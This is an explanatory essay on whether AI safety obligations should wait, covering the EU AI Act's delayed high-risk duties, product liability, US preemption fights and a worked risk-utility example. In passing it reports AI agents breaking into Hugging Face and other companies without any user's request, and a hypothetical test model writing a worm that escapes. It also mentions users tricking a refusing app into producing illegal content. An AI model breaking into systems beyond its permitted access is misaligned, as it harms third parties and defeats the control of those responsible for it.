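# Should safety obligations for AI products wait for innovation, and does safety by design pay?

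## What the dispute is about and where the rules stand

A safety obligation is a legal duty to make a product safe, test it, warn about it, or pay for the harm it does. Makers of cars, medicines and electrical goods have had such obligations for decades. Governments and companies still disagree about which obligations should apply to AI products, and when. These products include chatbots, image generators, software that ranks job applicants, and agents that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some people think the technology is changing too fast for anyone to write sensible obligations yet. Others think the speed of change is a reason to set obligations now, before the harm spreads. A third group rejects the choice between innovation and safety, arguing that customers prefer products designed to be safe from the start, so careful work pays for itself whatever the law requires.

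### Whether, when, and whether firms would do it anyway

People often conflate three questions in this dispute: whether AI products should carry safety obligations at all, when those obligations should begin, and whether firms would do the safety work without being required to. An answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, led the Parliament's work on the law that this summer delayed a core part of the EU's AI Act. When Socialists and Greens called in October for new liability rules, Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Kokalari therefore accepts safety obligations but supports applying some of them later. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, rejects a government approval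 process for AI models but accepts product liability. He argued in September that this liability and market pressure already discipline the companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

What firms would do without a legal duty is a separate question from whether and when to impose one. People who believe that most companies test their products anyway might still disagree about a duty, with some wanting it to catch the companies that don't and others opposing it as extra paperwork. Evidence that buyers pay more for a safer chatbot would help predict what firms do voluntarily, but it wouldn't settle when a legal duty should start.

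### Advance duties and product liability

Safety obligations differ in when they take effect. A maker must meet advance ("ex ante") duties before or while it sells the product. Product liability applies after harm occurs ("ex post"), when an injured person claims compensation from the maker of a defective product.

Take a baby monitor with a camera and an internet connection. Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required its maker to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. A full notification must follow within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This is an advance duty, and it applies whether or not the flaw has hurt anyone. Now suppose that the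 monitor overheats and sets fire to the nursery. The family does not have to wait for a regulator. It can sue, and in the EU it must prove that the monitor was defective, that the family suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective there if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. (Many American courts use a risk-utility test instead, which weighs the harm that a safer design would prevent against that design's cost and lost usefulness.)

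A chatbot falls under the same two kinds of rule, advance duties and product liability. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required the provider to ensure that the chatbot tells users they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A provider that ignores this duty breaks the law even if no user is harmed. If a user is diagnosed with depression after months of conversation and blames the chatbot's design, the claim falls under product liability.

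Proof is harder here than with the burnt nursery, because the company holds the test results and design records, and the depression may have several causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly addresses this. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*, an injured person can ask the court for relevant evidence that the maker holds. If proof is still excessively difficult, a court may accept that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage. The directive also counts medically recognised psychological harm as injury. Liability is "no-fault", so the claimant need not show that the maker was careless, and the Council of the European Union's published text extends it to software.

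Older product liability law assumes that a product stays much as it was when it left the factory, but a chatbot may change with every update. *AI Trends for 2026*, from the law-firm publication MoFo Tech, therefore concludes that rules about process, such as testing, documentation and risk management, may suit AI better than strict liability. Sacks would give more weight to strict liability than to process rules.

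EU law links the two kinds of obligation at one point. A court will presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the sort of damage the claimant suffered. An advance duty can therefore help both regulators and injured people who sue. When a legislature delays such a requirement, claimants also wait longer for the presumption.

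### Harm to people who did not choose the product

Much of the harm at issue in AI is third-party harm, which falls on people who neither bought nor chose the product, unlike the parents who chose the baby monitor or the user who chose the chatbot. If an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants and it wrongly ranks a good applicant two-hundredth, that applicant loses the job. This summer OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face had not chosen those agents over a safer alternative.

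A buyer's choice mainly protects the buyer. An employer buying software to rank job applicants compares programs on price, speed and how well the shortlisted people turn out. The employer loses something when a program overlooks a good candidate, but it never meets that candidate, so it can't easily see the loss or reward a more accurate competitor. Applicants would gladly pay for fewer errors, but they are not party to the sale.

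"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic naked image, are a starker case. The customer is paying for the harm itself, so an app that refused would lose the sale, and competition for customers cannot help the person in the photograph. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now bans systems that their provider intends for making such images. It also bans systems with lawful purposes that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider can keep developing the underlying ability to edit images, but it may not put the unguarded system on the market.

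Product liability gives third parties some protection too. Under the revised EU directive, any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought it. But the directive covers only death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally. The rejected job applicant has suffered none of these harms and would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination law. A company such as Hugging Face cannot claim under the directive because it is not a natural person.

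The directive applies to products that a maker has put on the market or into service, so it is also unclear who pays when an AI agent does damage during a test. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents have brought this question back into European politics. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said in the October debate. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, and the Socialists want it revived.

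### The European Union's calendar

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026 and changed several start dates. The table combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the start dates of the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty and the revised liability directive.

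| Date | What begins in the EU | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; deepfakes must carry labels | In force |
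| 11 September 2026 | Makers of digital products must report exploited security flaws | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time that older image, audio, video and text generators had to add machine-readable marks | In force |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised product liability for products, including software, that reach the market after this date | Imminent |
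| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

"High-risk" is a legal category that covers two groups of AI systems. One is stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other is AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Providers in both groups will have to manage risks, check for bias, secure their systems against attack and put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements before sale. The Omnibus delayed these duties by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by twelve for AI inside products, on the ground that the technical standards and national authorities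 were not ready.

A high-risk system already on the market when the new dates arrive must meet the new requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so one lawful sale before the date also exempts later copies. For example, a lender's credit-scoring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be sold unchanged in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

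The liability directive has a similar cutoff. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that products on the market before the changeover stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. How long a chatbot stays under the old rules will depend on which updates courts consider substantial.

The Omnibus left one set of duties unchanged, those for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, like the models behind the best-known chatbots. The most advanced count as posing systemic risk, which means harm on a large scale, for instance through chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, lists the duties that Article 55 of the AI Act has placed on their providers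 since August 2025. They must run and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

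These duties carried no penalty for the first year because the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). By late October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents.

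So the postponement is narrower than it can sound. Advance duties already apply to the EU's most advanced models, but a program that sorts job applications does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of AI products. People harmed by a chatbot rely mostly on state product liability law, and most AI-specific duties also come from the states. California has gone furthest. Its two best-known statutes are SB 53, which places obligations on developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, designed for conversation and company, and requires disclosure and safety protocols for their dealings with minors. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues,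 2025) cites both as evidence that states were acting while the federal government removed rules.

The White House objects to this division of labour. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats state-by-state regulation as a burdensome patchwork. According to MoFo Tech, it directs federal agencies to work with Congress towards a single, minimally burdensome national standard. It also authorises the Department of Justice to challenge conflicting state laws through an AI Litigation Task Force. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Californian laws stand unless a court sets them aside or Congress overrides them.

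Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group criticised it as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate, but progress could be slow, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections concerned electricity costs.

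The November midterms changed the prospects for federal AI legislation more than they changed the law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. The president could still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to favour light rules because the administration wants to keep its light-touch approach.

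The UK government has put international principles ahead of a dedicated AI bill. The UK does not yet have an equivalent of the EU's schedule of AI duties.

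## The case for letting safety obligations wait

Some people who want safety obligations to wait still think AI can be dangerous. Dean Ball, whom the writer Yascha Mounk introduces as the primary staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of general superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 percent. He regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat. Yet in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball argued that most proposals for governing AI had come too early.

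There are four independent arguments for letting safety obligations wait. Legislators may not yet know which risks to target. Obligations may delay useful products, and the people who miss out on the benefits never appear in reports of harm. Compliance may cost small companies and strict regions more than it costs their rivals. Legislatures also seldom repeal rules, so an early mistake may last for decades.

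### Rules may aim at the wrong risk

Ball worries most about how little anyone knows about the form that AI and its business will take. AI companies might sell an interchangeable service, as utilities do, or dominate the economy as Standard Oil once dominated oil. A law written for one of these futures could do damage in the other. For example, legislators who fear an AI that escapes control might make it hard to publish open models, which anyone can download and run. But Ball thinks the larger danger may be a few enormously powerful companies, and open models would help limit their power. He admits he could be wrong about open models too.

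The technology raises the same difficulty. Future models may keep learning after release, either by consulting a very long record of their past work or by changing their own weights, the internal numbers that determine their behaviour. Ball says the two designs would need completely different rules. If the weights change every day, a test done before release no longer describes the model a week later.

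In *Regulating AI*, an American Enterprise Institute interview, Bronwyn Howell contrasts AI with medicine. Howell argues that to put guardrails around a new product, someone has to know which harms to look for. With a new drug, the people at risk are those who take it, and earlier research gives some idea of a safe dose. Few AI products have that kind of information available. The economist John Cochrane, quoted at length in Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*, goes further and claims that nobody has ever foreseen the social consequences of a new technology, from movable type to social media. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes a similar point about the printing press in a newspaper column. He adds that users will be at fault for some harms from AI and that licensing tends to turn into bureaucratic squabbles.

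This argument is strong against attempts to steer AI's broad effects on society, but much weaker against harms that have already happened. Banning nudification apps didn't require predicting the future, because people were already using them. Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats, such as attacks on today's encryption by future quantum computers, and for duties that would help in almost any future, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers. For him, the case for waiting also gets weaker as evidence comes in. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later because he was impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

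Regulators can check only afterwards whether an early rule missed its target. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ball expects such thresholds to work less well over time and would instead use companies' research spending to decide which ones to cover. Regulators can test his prediction by comparing the models above the threshold with the models that turn out to be dangerous.

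### Delay withholds benefits

Suppose a hospital program would prevent 40 deaths a month, and a legal duty to test it delays its release by six months. During the delay, 240 patients die whom the program would have saved. No newspaper reports these deaths, because the patients die of illnesses they already had. But if the program harms a patient after release, the victim can be identified, and there is a lawsuit and perhaps an inquiry. A legislator who counts only the harm done by the program will demand too much testing.

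The opportunity-cost argument is that the 240 lives lost to delay should be weighed against the lives that testing saves. Testing can still be worthwhile. If there is a 30 percent chance that the tests will reveal a flaw that would have killed 1,000 people, they save 300 lives on average, which justifies the delay.

Safeguards can withhold benefits even when they cause no delay. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and would gain if their costs fell, describes an application that refuses to produce illegal content but can still be tricked into it by a persistent user. To bring that risk close to zero, the provider might refuse whole subjects, make every answer more generic or force users to fill in structured prompts, which would make the product worse for all its honest users. Ball gives the example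 of laws that block AI mental health services, and he attributes these laws to professions protecting their jobs. Under such a law, people who cannot find or afford a therapist lose a possible source of help, and nobody records that loss.

In 2026, hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures, including Cowen, signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, they expect that this could bring enormous wealth and large-scale job displacement. The more powerful AI becomes, the more people lose when it is delayed, but a bad release also does more harm.

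This argument is the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can observe how a product would have performed in the months when it was not on sale. It is also stronger for duties that cause long delays, such as getting a regulator's approval, which can take months, than for duties that cause almost no delay, such as telling users that a chatbot is an AI.

### Compliance costs favour large firms and lax regions

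Some compliance costs are roughly the same whatever the size of the company. A $200,000 audit would take 10% of the yearly revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million, but only 0.0004% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. Andreessen Horowitz therefore argues that audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures protect the incumbents they are supposed to restrain. It also warns that lawsuits could create a "liability cartel", in which only companies that can afford years in court stay in the market.

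The firm has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others accept part of it. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind this summer's amending law, states that the compliance burden falls disproportionately on small and medium-sized companies. It proposed simplifying some duties for smaller firms, including technical documentation. This shows that a legislature can reduce smaller firms' disadvantage without postponing the duty for everyone.

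The size of the costs is disputed. Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter, reports an estimate that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add only 1 to 2 percent in overhead. The objection is that this holds only if a company can hire evaluators and leave them to work separately from everyone else. In practice, engineers have to coordinate with the evaluators, and each new version takes longer to finish. Accounts that list only the evaluators' salaries would not include that lost time.

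The argument also applies between countries. The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), presents AI as an international contest and aims to remove rules that hinder American companies. Patrick McLaughlin worries about the combined burden of many state laws within the United States. He compares them to the tollbooths on the medieval Rhine, where ships had to stop at one after another (Hoover Institution, *The Regulatory State(s)*, 2026).

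Moving abroad doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act, which applies to any company that sells in the EU. A start-up that leaves Paris for Texas still has to comply if it wants French customers. Still, strict rules might lead companies to launch elsewhere first, or investors to fund fewer European start-ups. Researchers could test these claims, and the claim about small firms, using records of launch dates, investment and compliance budgets.

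### Early mistakes may last

On 22 October 2026 Cowen argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because the rules are likely to become excessive later, and too little regulation early on would partly make up for that. He thinks much of the American economy ends up overregulated once regulation begins. *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach as EU Phases in* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes him as writing that "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger".

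Ball argues that a mistaken rule might persist because it creates institutions and groups that benefit from it and then defend it. Therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions could use AI rules to protect jobs, and he expects interest groups to capture any central AI regulator, even one founded to prevent catastrophes.

Cowen offered no data for his generalisation about how often governments repeal or relax their rules, though researchers can count this, and there are counterexamples. McLaughlin points to Idaho, Virginia and British Columbia as places where deregulation worked. The EU also postponed some of the AI Act's central duties before they applied. *The AI Omnibus*, an account by the civil society group AlgorithmWatch of a joint analysis with other European organisations, criticises this postponement and calls the result a rollback of safeguards. Rules may be hard to remove in general,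 but companies and governments that wanted the AI Act changed did not have to wait decades.

Another problem with Cowen's ledger is that it adds up errors over a century, which makes sense only if losses to one group of people can cancel losses to another. Someone injured by an unsafe product in 2027 gains nothing if regulators are too cautious in 2060.

Failing to regulate can be as hard to undo as regulating badly. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where shortcuts taken to meet a deadline make every later change harder. They argue that the US government builds up a similar debt when it stretches old laws, written for other industries, to cover new technology. Congress never properly regulated data brokers, cloud computing or app stores, and AI companies now build on all three.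 The companies that grew large without rules have their own reasons to defend the status quo. The ratchet argument therefore favours waiting only if an early rule is harder to reverse than an early absence of rules.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

European companies asked for a delay well before they got one. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty of them, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed its own postponement that November. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech* (2025) reported that the postponement was meant to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive.

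The Commission also argued for delay on practical grounds, because the tools for complying were not ready. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards are meant to turn them into specific steps. Adam Leon Smith explains in a newsletter that a company that follows these harmonised standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it meets the law's requirements. Without standards, a company that makes hiring software has to make its own case that its bias checks are good enough, which is more complicated and expensive. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025 but missed the deadline.

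National governments were late as well. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. Until they name them, the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems cannot obtain official status. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers this the more serious failure. Standards are voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways, but the Act cannot operate without authorities to enforce it.

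The Commission has been less clear about alternatives to standards. One of its officials said in November 2025 that there was "no plan B" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *There's no plan B over AI Act’s standards, EU Commission official says*). But CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case the standards are still missing in 2027.

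The practical reason and the competitiveness reason support different kinds of delay. If missing standards are the only problem, the duties should begin once the standards exist. The Commission's original proposal took roughly this approach, tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the adopted law sets fixed dates. If the duties themselves make European companies uncompetitive, finishing the standards will not solve the problem, and there will be the same demand for more time in 2027.

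Evidence for the practical reason is easy to find, because anyone can see whether a standard or an authority exists. The competitiveness claim received much less scrutiny. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs, but those savings are not evidence that companies will innovate more. It carried out no impact assessment of the amendments, arguing that they were technical and left no policy options worth comparing.

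Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks that the AI Act overregulates, but she also criticises the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Raposo argues that the EU postponed the deadlines without fixing the law's problems. The same standards are supposed to serve healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits a hospital may be almost useless to a school. Few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once. Only a handful of leading developers can say with confidence whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold.

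Raposo finds the same weakness in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes, so it has little reason to volunteer. The new law gives member states another year to open their sandboxes and adds an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller firms. Raposo welcomes the help for smaller firms but still sees confusion about which authority supervises what.

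This criticism challenges the competition argument, because uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope with it. A delay that leaves the rules unclear can hurt the start-ups it was meant to help. AlgorithmWatch wants stronger safeguards than Raposo does, but both say the Commission should have worked on standards, guidance and enforcement instead of reopening the law.

### What would apply in the meantime

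Proposals to wait differ in how long they would last and in what would protect people until then. The broadest would stop all new duties for years. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* recounts that the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, and that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. This year's bipartisan House draft would impose a similar bar for three years. The EU's delay is narrower still, because it leaves the Act's other duties in force.

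Andreessen Horowitz would rely mainly on liability after harm occurs and would not require approval beforehand. Its guide compares two ways for the state to prevent fraud: prosecuting people who commit it, or requiring everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might use it. The firm prefers prosecution and wants enforcement agencies to have the staff and money for it. The firm would have courts presume that a user who prompts an AI to do something unlawful is responsible, unless the developer was clearly at fault. It allows for special rules in medicine and mental health, and for products that children use.

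But it also proposes limits on liability. Legislators would consider capping damages and barring claims brought too long after release, and a company partly at fault would pay only its own share. These limits weaken the protection meant to replace advance duties, because a developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm has less reason to prevent the rest. A presumption about users is also little help when an AI agent breaks into another company even though no user asked it to.

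Ball takes liability more seriously as a threat to the industry. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he explains that American software companies have largely escaped liability because most liability law concerns physical harm and customers sign contracts that disclaim the companies' responsibility. He doubts that this protection will last for AI. Judges could extend liability to AI without new legislation, so he calls defending the status quo the riskiest course for developers.

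Ball offers two compromises, both of which give a firm legal protection, called a safe harbour, if it meets stated safety requirements. In the first, developers accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. In the second, the industry or a standards body sets best practices, and companies that follow them are protected. A start-up could ignore the practices and still sell its product, but it would have to insure itself against lawsuits. He also sketches a more ambitious system in which AI programs negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with stricter terms for a hospital than for a florist.

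Contracts don't deal well with harm to third parties, because bystanders haven't signed them. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would have no part in negotiating the amount. He also accepts that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore losses that large. For those risks, he suggests shared insurance, as in the nuclear industry, or technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophes.

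### Whether safety has to cost innovation

Herbosch rejects the assumption that legislators must choose between safety and innovation. He examines the AI Act and the proposed American moratorium through liability and discrimination law, and concludes that both fail by their own standards. A moratorium does not help an injured person prove who was at fault, and in his view the AI Act's sweeping requirements do not deal with that problem well either.

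His alternative is a "Pareto principle" of finding the few measures that provide most of the safety with little burden. The main ones are good documentation and clear accountability, built into existing law. If the maker of a hiring program has to keep records of how it ranks people, a rejected applicant has evidence to show a court, and the maker has given up little. This is close to Ball's support for transparency rules, although Ball is much more suspicious of regulation. The approach works less well for more burdensome duties. Requiring six months of testing before release may be worthwhile, but it involves a real trade-off between safety and innovation.

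Another reply to the competition argument is that a lead gained by dropping safeguards does not last. If one company skips three months of testing to release first, its rivals can do the same, whereas a better research team would take them years to copy. They all then sell less safe products, and none is ahead. A serious accident could also turn the public against the whole industry. Andreessen Horowitz, whose funds run for ten to twenty years, says that a market built on unsafe practices would destroy value for investors like itself. But a short lead can still be worth having if the first customers stay. A company that signs up most of the hospitals in those three months may keep them after its rivals catch up, because changing suppliers is expensive and the staff have already learned the program.

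## The case for setting incentives at the outset

People who want safety obligations early argue that companies design products around what earns or costs them money, and that a design gets harder to change once users, data and revenue depend on it. They worry about this kind of lock-in because a hospital that keeps its first supplier to avoid the expense of changing, for example, also keeps the safety flaws in that supplier's program. A financial reason to be careful should therefore do the most good while engineers are still making the basic design choices.

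A start-up designing a companion chatbot might earn money from monthly subscriptions. Its engineers could train the model to keep people talking for as long as possible, or to wind a conversation down when the user seems distressed. Longer conversations sell more subscriptions. If a user becomes ill after months of long conversations, the start-up pays nothing unless somebody sues and wins, so its managers have little reason to pay for work on distress. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, complained in 2025 that companies had designed chatbots to protect "their own bottom line", according to a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

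Choosing the safer chatbot at the design stage might take the start-up a few weeks of engineering. Three years later, the company has a million users who are attached to the chatbot's personality, other companies have built apps on the model, and investors expect the revenue to continue. Making the same change now means retraining the model and losing customers, and some users have already been hurt.

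This argument is weaker for fixes that are easy to add later. A company can quickly add a filter to a chatbot, and the filter may cost no more in the third year than in the first. Changing what the whole business depends on is much harder. Acting early also faces the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do.

Ball and Howell object that nobody knows which harms to legislate against, but supporters of early incentives reply that legislators need less foresight to set an incentive than to write a detailed rule. A company that must pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has thought of. It can also prepare for unknown dangers by keeping good records, releasing a product in stages and making features easy to switch off.

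### The Center for Humane Technology's framework

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit known for its criticism of social media, argues in *Policy in Action* that early intervention can change the course of AI and that companies should consider consumer safety from the start of design. Its detailed proposal, *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, combines product liability with advance duties to test and disclose.

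The framework covers only "inherently dangerous" AI. This includes the most capable general-purpose models, which the framework defines using a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. It also includes systems of any size used for certain purposes, such as making decisions about jobs, credit, housing or health care, or operating critical infrastructure. Companion chatbots are not among these uses, so a chatbot like the start-up's would be covered only if its model were powerful enough to qualify. This is a surprising gap, given how much of the American debate concerns chatbots and teenagers.

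The framework classifies the AI systems it covers as products and their developers as manufacturers. Without that classification, product liability may not apply to these systems, because American courts usually treat standalone software as a service, as Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asks why parents who can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child should not be able to sue the maker of an AI.

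The developer then owes a duty of care, meaning that it must take reasonable care in designing the product and in warning people about it. The duty extends to misuse that the developer could have foreseen. A developer can breach it in two ways:

- **Unsafe design.** The developer is liable if the product fails the risk-utility test because a safer design would have been worth its cost.
- **Missing warnings.** The developer is liable if it could and should have given an adequate warning. For example, if tests show that a hiring program ranks translated CVs too low, the developer should tell employers so in language they can understand.

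The duty continues after release. A developer must act in good time on any new danger that a careful developer would have learned of, for instance by updating or recalling the product and telling the companies that use it. This partly deals with the problem of chatbots that change with every update.

The developer's duty to third parties is less clear. The framework describes a duty to business and individual consumers, and to people who use or misuse the product. A rejected job applicant is neither a consumer nor a user. The framework is probably meant to protect the applicant, since it lists hiring among the dangerous uses and lets any person sue, but a statute would have to make that explicit.

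Most of the liability falls on developers, because the Center thinks they can prevent harm at the lowest cost to society. Deployers, the companies that put a system to use, have their own duties to manage risks and disclose information. A deployer that materially changes a model takes on the developer's responsibilities. Small businesses that only deploy AI are exempt.

Before any harm occurs, the developer must also test the system, reduce the risks it finds and publish an AI Data Sheet. The idea comes from the safety sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals. An AI Data Sheet would describe:

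- the system's intended uses
- the sources and volume of its training data
- the foreseeable risks and what the developer has done about them
- the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing)

The sheet would be part of the product's terms and conditions, and users could rely on its contents. Developers of the most capable models would also register it with the Department of Commerce. The department could ask a court to order a company to comply.

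### The risk-utility test with numbers

The following figures are invented. A chatbot has one million users, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of suffering serious harm from it. Each case costs $3 million. The expected harm per year is:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $3 million = $30 million

That is ten cases a year. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 40 percent of them, saving $12 million a year, and would cost $7 million in engineering and lost usefulness. The design without the safeguard is then defective, because the safeguard would save more than it costs. If the safeguard cost $15 million, leaving it out would be reasonable, even though ten people a year would still be harmed.

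The result depends on five estimates. The table gives the value at which each would reverse the result if the other four stayed the same.

| Estimate | Value in the example | Value at which the result reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1,000,000 | about 583,000 |
| Yearly chance of serious harm | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 171,000 |
| Cost per case | $3 million | $1.75 million |
| Share of cases prevented | 40% | about 23% |
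| Cost and lost usefulness | $7 million | $12 million |

A court can get the number of users from the company's records, and courts often assign a monetary value to injuries. The company knows what its engineers cost, and it can estimate lost usefulness by giving the safeguard to some customers and comparing them with the rest. The share of injuries the safeguard prevents is harder to establish. Testers can stage dangerous conversations and count how many the safeguard interrupts, but interrupting a conversation does not always prevent an injury.

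The yearly chance of harm would be the hardest to estimate, because serious harm is so rare. If the developer tested the chatbot on 100,000 people for a year, it would expect one case and have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. To be 95 percent confident that the true chance was below 1 in 171,000, it would need about half a million people to use the chatbot for a year without a case. The developer would also have to separate the illnesses the chatbot caused from those that would have occurred anyway. A court has a further difficulty, because under the framework it must judge the design as it stood at release, before most of this evidence existed.

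Even if a design is defective, its victims may not win compensation. The safeguard would have spared four of the ten victims, but nobody knows which four. Each claimant has to prove that the defect more likely than not caused the harm, and based on these figures alone the likelihood is 40 percent, so all ten could lose. A claimant has a much better case if their chat history shows that the safeguard would have activated, so the outcome may depend on the records the developer keeps.

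### Whether ordinary negligence law is enough

One objection is that none of this is necessary, because American law already requires companies to be careful. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, agree that companies have this duty. Negligence law requires them to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, whether or not those people are customers. In one of the paper's examples, researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The company may already be liable for the damage. Negligence law may even work better in this case than the Center's framework, which judges a product at its release and so fits accidents during testing poorly.

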